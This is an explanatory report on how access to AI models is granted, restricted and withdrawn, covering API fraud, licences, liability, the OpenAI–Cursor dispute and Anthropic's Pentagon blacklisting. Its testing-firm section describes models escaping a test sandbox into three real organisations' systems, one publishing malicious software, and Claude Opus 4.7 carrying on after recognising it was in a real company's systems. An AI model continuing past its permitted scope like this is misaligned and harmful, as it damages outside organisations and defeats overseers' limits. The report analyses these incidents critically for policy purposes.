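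In response, Anthropic built classifiers to detect this kind of traffic and shared technical warning signs with other AI companies, cloud platforms and authorities. It also tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, the types the fraudsters had used most often. Those checks will slow down real students and small companies too.

### A testing firm with reduced safeguards

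Giving outside testers extra access can also go wrong. Irregular, a security firm, builds simulated networks in which developers can measure how well their models hack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company's models kept their safety training in these tests but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring, so that the tests could measure their full ability.

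The models were supposed to have no internet connection, and Anthropic told them in its instructions that they had none, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left the connection open. In six test runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations, mostly because they thought the systems were part of the exercise. In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real computers then installed.

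In this case, an approved firm held the permission, and nobody stole or resold it. But nobody tested the network before the models started or watched the logs during the runs. The written limit was a poor substitute for these checks. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, but carried on.

The incidents began in April and came to light in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for anything similar. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that a wider search of about 481 million transcripts brought the total to four evaluations, all built by the same partner. According to Ofonagoro (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the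 Same Testing Vendor*, incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly involved one vendor.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised to monitor test runs continuously and check its vendors more rigorously. It also claimed that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, objected that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate this claim while Anthropic withheld the logs. Anthropic had said in July that it was discussing an independent review by the evaluation organisation METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

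### Matching defences to failures

Each of the main defences works against some of these failures and does almost nothing about others.

| Defence | Where it would help most | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived keys | Keys left in public code or posts | Accounts opened by fraud |
| Keys bound to a device | Keys copied from a website or a platform's store | A holder who relays requests |
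| Separate environments for vendors | The testing incidents, and perhaps Mythos | Resale by ordinary customers |
| Detection shared between developers | Copying through thousands of accounts | One person lending access to a few friends |

Short-lived keys are probably the easiest improvement. If a contractor accidentally publishes a key that expires after an hour, a thief who finds it the next day can't use it. But the contractor's software has to get a new key each hour. If it does so with a permanent password stored in the same file as the key, the thief can use that password to get new keys. Allowing only the contractor's device to request keys prevents this.

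A vendor's separate environment should contain only the model the vendor is working on, and the developer should control the environment's network connections and receive its logs. In the Mythos case, a guessed address would then have given access to the model only if the contractor was already working on it. At Irregular, the developer could itself have tested the connection before each series of runs. However, a sealed environment may be a less realistic test of what a model would do on the open internet. A vendor that serves several developers can also repeat one configuration mistake in every environment it builds, so the developers need to tell one another about any faults they find.

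Fraud across many accounts is the hardest kind for a single developer to detect. Suppose one payment card is behind four accounts at each of five developers. No single developer would have much reason to investigate, because four accounts might belong to a family or a small office. If the developers pooled their records, they could see that the card was behind twenty accounts.

Sharing that information, though, would mean telling competitors something about their customers, and it would make a false alarm more damaging. The security firm's ordinary work looks a lot like an attack. If one developer suspends the firm by mistake, its contractors can switch to another company's model, but a shared warning could cut them off from every developer's models on the same day.

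## Contracts, law and the power to withdraw access

Developers use contracts to cover what they can't check through credentials and servers, such as whether a contractor is relaying a friend's questions to the model. A breach gives the developer grounds to cut off a customer or claim damages.

A contract generally binds only the parties who agreed to it. In the running example, the developer has a contract with the security firm, and the firm has contracts with its eight contractors, but the developer has none with the contractors. The developer can therefore put a flow-down clause in its contract with the firm, which requires the firm to repeat certain limits in its own contracts and to make the contractors do the same with anyone they bring in.

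Flow-down clauses serve the same purpose as certificate chains, but no machine checks a contract before work begins. If a firm forgets to include the clause in a contractor's contract, the contractor can still start work, and the developer can probably take action only against the firm.

Firms can also forget to make their obligations to clients end when their permission to use the model ends. Suppose the developer ends the firm's permission on day 40, but the firm has promised client A a finished code review on day 60. Unless client A's contract allows for the loss of the model, the firm still owes the review.

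### Products, keys and affiliates

Developers' standard terms usually let customers build products on a model but not sell access to the model itself. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms let customers use Claude in products for their own users, but prohibited reselling the service without Anthropic's approval. Google's general API terms prohibited sublicensing an API or offering other people a program that works in substantially the same way. OpenAI's business terms prohibited customers from buying, selling or transferring API keys.

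Under terms like these, the firm could sell client A a tool that reviews code, but a gateway that forwarded any question to the model would look much more like resale. Giving a contractor a key may count as transferring it, depending on whether the contract treats contractors as part of the customer.

A contract that covers "the customer and its affiliates" covers every company under the same ownership. If the customer's owner buys another company, the contract covers that company as well, without anyone asking the developer. A developer can prevent this by naming the affiliates in the contract, or by reserving the right to cancel if the customer comes under new ownership.

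### Licences that each recipient must pass on

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has no account to suspend, so a licence has to carry all the limits. Three well-known licences do this in different ways:

| Licence | What someone who passes the model on must do |
|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | Include a copy of the licence, display "Built with Llama", and begin the name of any model made from it with "Llama" |
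| Gemma 3 (Google) | Include a copy of the terms and write the use restrictions into any agreement with the next user |
| OpenRAIL-M, one of the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) | Include a copy of the licence and write the use restrictions into any agreement with the next user |

Google's terms for Gemma 3 count offering the model through an API as distribution, so a company that does this must bind its customers by contract even if it never shares the weights. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", though it has no obvious way to restrict a copy on someone's own computer.

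Meta's licence also limits who may hold the permission. A company needed a separate licence from Meta if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out. Meta doesn't license the model's image-handling versions to companies based in the European Union, but it lets people there use products that contain them. A German firm could therefore buy a tool that an American supplier had built on a model the German firm wasn't licensed to download.

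*From Hugging Face to GitHub*, a 2025 study by James Jewitt and colleagues, measured how often such conditions get lost. It collected the licences of 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, and of 140,000 software projects on GitHub, and traced them from dataset to model and from model to application. In 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application, the application's permissive licence omitted restrictive conditions that the model's licence contained.

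This figure probably overstates how often people broke a licence. Programmers often license their own code permissively and have the program download the model separately, which needn't change the model's terms. OpenRAIL-M exempts accompanying code from its use restrictions. Even so, someone who reads only the application's licence won't learn about the model's restrictions and so can't pass them on.

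Jewitt and colleagues also built a prototype that compares licences automatically, using almost 200 rules about particular clauses. It could resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. Such a tool can show an honest developer which notice to add, but it can't check whether the next user obeys that notice.

### Who answers for harm

When a permission has passed through several parties, the loss often falls on whoever signed the least favourable contracts. Suppose a contractor carelessly lets the model run an attack that takes down client A's systems, at a cost of $2 million. The client claims the whole amount from the firm. The firm's contract with the contractor caps the contractor's liability at $100,000. The developer's terms cap its liability at a year's fees, as is common, and the firm's fees were $60,000. Even if the contractor and the developer were both at fault, the firm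 would have to bear the remaining $1.84 million itself or claim it from an insurer.

European law leaves less of this to contracts. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must explain the model's abilities and limits well enough for those companies to meet their own legal duties. It must state the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use rules, licence, the form and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and what a company needs to integrate the model. It must also describe the type and origin of the training data, although the provider may protect its trade secrets.

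Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission doesn't count a licence as open source if it excludes companies with many users, so Meta would not get the exemption for a model under the Llama licence.

A company further down the chain can also take on the duties of the company above it. The AI Act sets stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants. Once those rules apply, a client that turned the firm's general-purpose writing tool into one that ranks job applicants would become the provider of a high-risk system. The firm would normally have to help the client with information and technical access. It would not have to hand over its documentation if it had clearly specified that nobody should turn the tool into a high-risk system, so it has good reason to put that limit in its contracts.

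A separate EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was negligent. If several companies are liable, the person can claim the full amount from any one of them, and the companies then split the cost among themselves. A contract between the companies can't reduce what the injured person receives. But the directive protects people, so client A couldn't use it to recover a company's lost revenue.

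### OpenAI and Cursor

Contracts also determine why and how quickly a party can lose a permission. Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, nearly lost access to OpenAI's because of a change of ownership.

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would end its contract with Cursor. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI proposed to stop supplying its models on 12 November, giving Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided. Until then, Cursor would keep the OpenAI models it already had but get no new ones, including Astra, OpenAI's next flagship.

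OpenAI objected to Cursor's new owner, Elon Musk, whose companies it said had a record of violating contracts. It did not accuse Cursor itself of breaking any rules. According to OpenAI, Twitter broke its contract after Musk bought the company, and Musk admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI.

IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) gave a less flattering explanation, that OpenAI was using access to its models as "a competitive instrument". OpenAI sells Codex, a rival coding tool, and stood to benefit if programmers left Cursor. Both explanations may be partly right. The cancellation clause let OpenAI act without proving that SpaceX had misused the models.

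Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by entering their own API keys and paying OpenAI's standard prices (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Each programmer would then have had permission directly from OpenAI, with Cursor supplying only the software. However, their questions and the models' answers would presumably still have passed through an editor that SpaceX controlled, so this would have done little to address OpenAI's concern that SpaceX might misuse its technology.

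OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. On 12 November, it extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build at the end of the month, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that gives Grok Build access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* reports that the agreement has stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

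OpenAI hasn't said what the protections are, so outsiders can't tell whether they solved the problem it described in August. Clubic relays guesses from the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX may hope to rent computing capacity to OpenAI, but neither is confirmed. The programmers and companies that relied on Cursor spent three months not knowing which models they would have, because of a dispute they had no part in.

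### The Pentagon and Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over limits that Anthropic wanted to keep on the use of its model, Claude. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful uses", while Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Claude was the only AI model running on the US military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The military used it through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, a defence software company.

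When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He issued the formal decision four days later, on 3 March, under two laws. Fortune (2026) called the step unprecedented and noted that it could force other government contractors to stop using Claude. The Pentagon could thus withdraw permission from companies that Anthropic had approved and was still willing to serve.

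Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that OpenAI at first accepted the demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after protests from the public and its staff.

#### The effect on contractors

Contractors felt the effects before a court had considered the matter. Two days before Hegseth's announcement, Axios reported that the Pentagon was asking its major suppliers how far they relied on Claude. Lockheed Martin confirmed receiving such a request. Soon afterwards, an investor at J2 Ventures said that ten of the firm's companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief. Companies with large defence contracts had more to lose by keeping Claude too long than by dropping it too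 early, and he said they were "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements".

The formal duties are narrower. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that contracts containing certain federal procurement clauses may require a company to identify and report where it uses Anthropic's products for government work. The company may also have to stop using them on the contract if the Pentagon directs it to. Whether this extends to office tasks such as accounting depends on the case. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the Pentagon has already told certain contractors to remove the products from some systems.

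These clauses also apply to subcontractors. If one of the security firm's clients supplies parts for a fighter jet, the firm might have to show which model each contractor used on that client's code. It could do this from its records if it had given each client a separate project, but if it had sent all its work through a shared key, it might have to stop using Claude for all its clients.

#### Two courts, two answers

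Anthropic challenged the decision under each law in a different court:

| | Federal court in California, August | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Was it punishment for Anthropic's public statements? | Yes | No, it followed the failure of contract talks |
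| Result | Decision unlawful | Decision upheld, two votes to one |

Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the Californian judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation". But the Pentagon needed to win only one of the two cases to keep Anthropic out.

The appeals court accepted that Anthropic could "manipulate" Claude because it had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter ClaudeGov, the government version, after installation. The court also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

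That fear is reasonable. Hosting a model appeals to developers because it lets them correct, restrict or withdraw the model at any time, including when a customer badly needs it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that, under the court's reasoning, a cloud company that threatened to cut off the government for not paying its bills might also count as a supply-chain risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials submitted a filing in its support, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that the Pentagon had made its decision first and found reasons afterwards. They also warned that no company could keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked led to a blacklisting.

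Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 18 November the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely here because the same court has reversed its panels' pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

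Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that this is the company's own estimate, not a court award.

### Who should decide

Developers currently make most access decisions themselves. They vet applicants for restricted models one at a time and negotiate special terms with large partners. OpenAI says it typically relies on custom contracts to ensure that a partner follows its rules and that the product is safe at scale.

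There are good arguments for letting developers control access. RUSI accepts that they have reasons to vet experts, give some of them models with fewer safeguards, control where the work happens and manage their own liability. Developers also know their models best, and can act within minutes when they find a dangerous flaw. A public authority would need technical staff and access to the same evidence to do as well.

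Developers compete with some of the companies they vet. A rejected security firm can't easily tell whether it failed a safety test or threatened a product the developer wants to sell. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what a company can do if it is denied access.

#### Approval by the government

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank in Washington, argues that the US government has already taken over part of the decision. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives this account of 2026:

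| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on AI, which says its provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applies export controls to two Anthropic models |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request |
| 8 July | Axios reports that the government has approved a broad launch |
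| Early August | The government reportedly completes a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but doesn't publish it |

The think tank concludes that the system is voluntary "in name only", because a developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic will hesitate to refuse a request. It stresses that Congress has not passed a law giving the president this power.

In June and July, OpenAI delayed a launch until the government agreed. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news", so the company would presumably have preferred to go ahead. The threat of punishment is a plausible inference from the timing, but it is harder to test while the framework is secret.

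The Center for American Progress worries most about favouritism. It imagines a government that lets one political party use a new model before an election and refuses the other, or holds back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Both cases are hypothetical, and the think tank is a strong critic of this administration. But under any president, an official who can approve models in secret could do the same, and outsiders would have no way to find out.

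Defenders of government control can reply that some models may be too dangerous for a company to release on its own judgement, and that a developer has favourites too. The Center for American Progress partly agrees. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

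#### Other countries' dependence

People outside the United States can't vote for the officials who make these decisions, and they have little influence over the developers. RUSI points out that allies learned from the Fable 5 suspension that they could lose a frontier model overnight.

Cursor had at least 76 days to prepare because its contract set terms for how OpenAI could cancel. A contract protects a customer far less when a government orders the developer to cut off access. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. That is a stronger commitment than most companies have made, but Microsoft might lose, and its customers could be without service during the case.

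Some countries are therefore building alternatives. RUSI lists a British group including BAE Systems and Thales UK that plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and regional projects such as Latin America's Latam-GPT. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. RUSI doubts that these projects will bring full independence. It warns that American restrictions could instead push countries towards Chinese models, which would weaken the security case for the restrictions.

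#### Appeals

Anthropic had the lawyers and money to sue the Pentagon under two laws, and it still took almost seven months to get two conflicting rulings. A small contractor that had built its product on Claude had no comparable way to object.

Urgency is the usual justification for making security decisions without a prior hearing. The appeals court excused the lack of a hearing before the designation partly because the Iran War began within days of the dispute. Urgency is a reason to act before a hearing, but it has little bearing on how long the measure should last without one. A temporary order that lapsed unless the government published its reasons and renewed it would allow quick action and still limit how long the measure lasted by default.

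#### Shared standards

RUSI proposes that developers and governments agree on published standards for access. The EU offers a partial model. Its AI Office can demand information from developers and test their models, using powers published in the AI Act. In the United States, the June order gives the government early access to models that cross a classified threshold.

RUSI would apply familiar rules from information security, such as giving people only the access they need and only for as long as they need it. It asks, for example, whether a security review needs the full 30 days of early access in the US order, or whether that is just the period the parties could agree on. The security firm has to answer much the same questions about a contractor.

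A common standard might also strengthen developers' bargaining position. Each developer now negotiates with the government alone, and a company that has just seen a rival lose its military contracts is in a weak position to refuse the government's demands. If every developer followed the same published rules, a government would have to challenge the rules openly instead of pressing one company at a time.

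RUSI accepts that standards bodies are slow. It suggests starting with a few basics, such as a shared vocabulary and published criteria for what triggers a review and who counts as a "trusted partner", and leaving formal standards until later. Developers could adopt some of these basics without waiting for a government, but they would find it harder to hold a government to them. RUSI also admits that a shared standard wouldn't remove the political pressure on developers.
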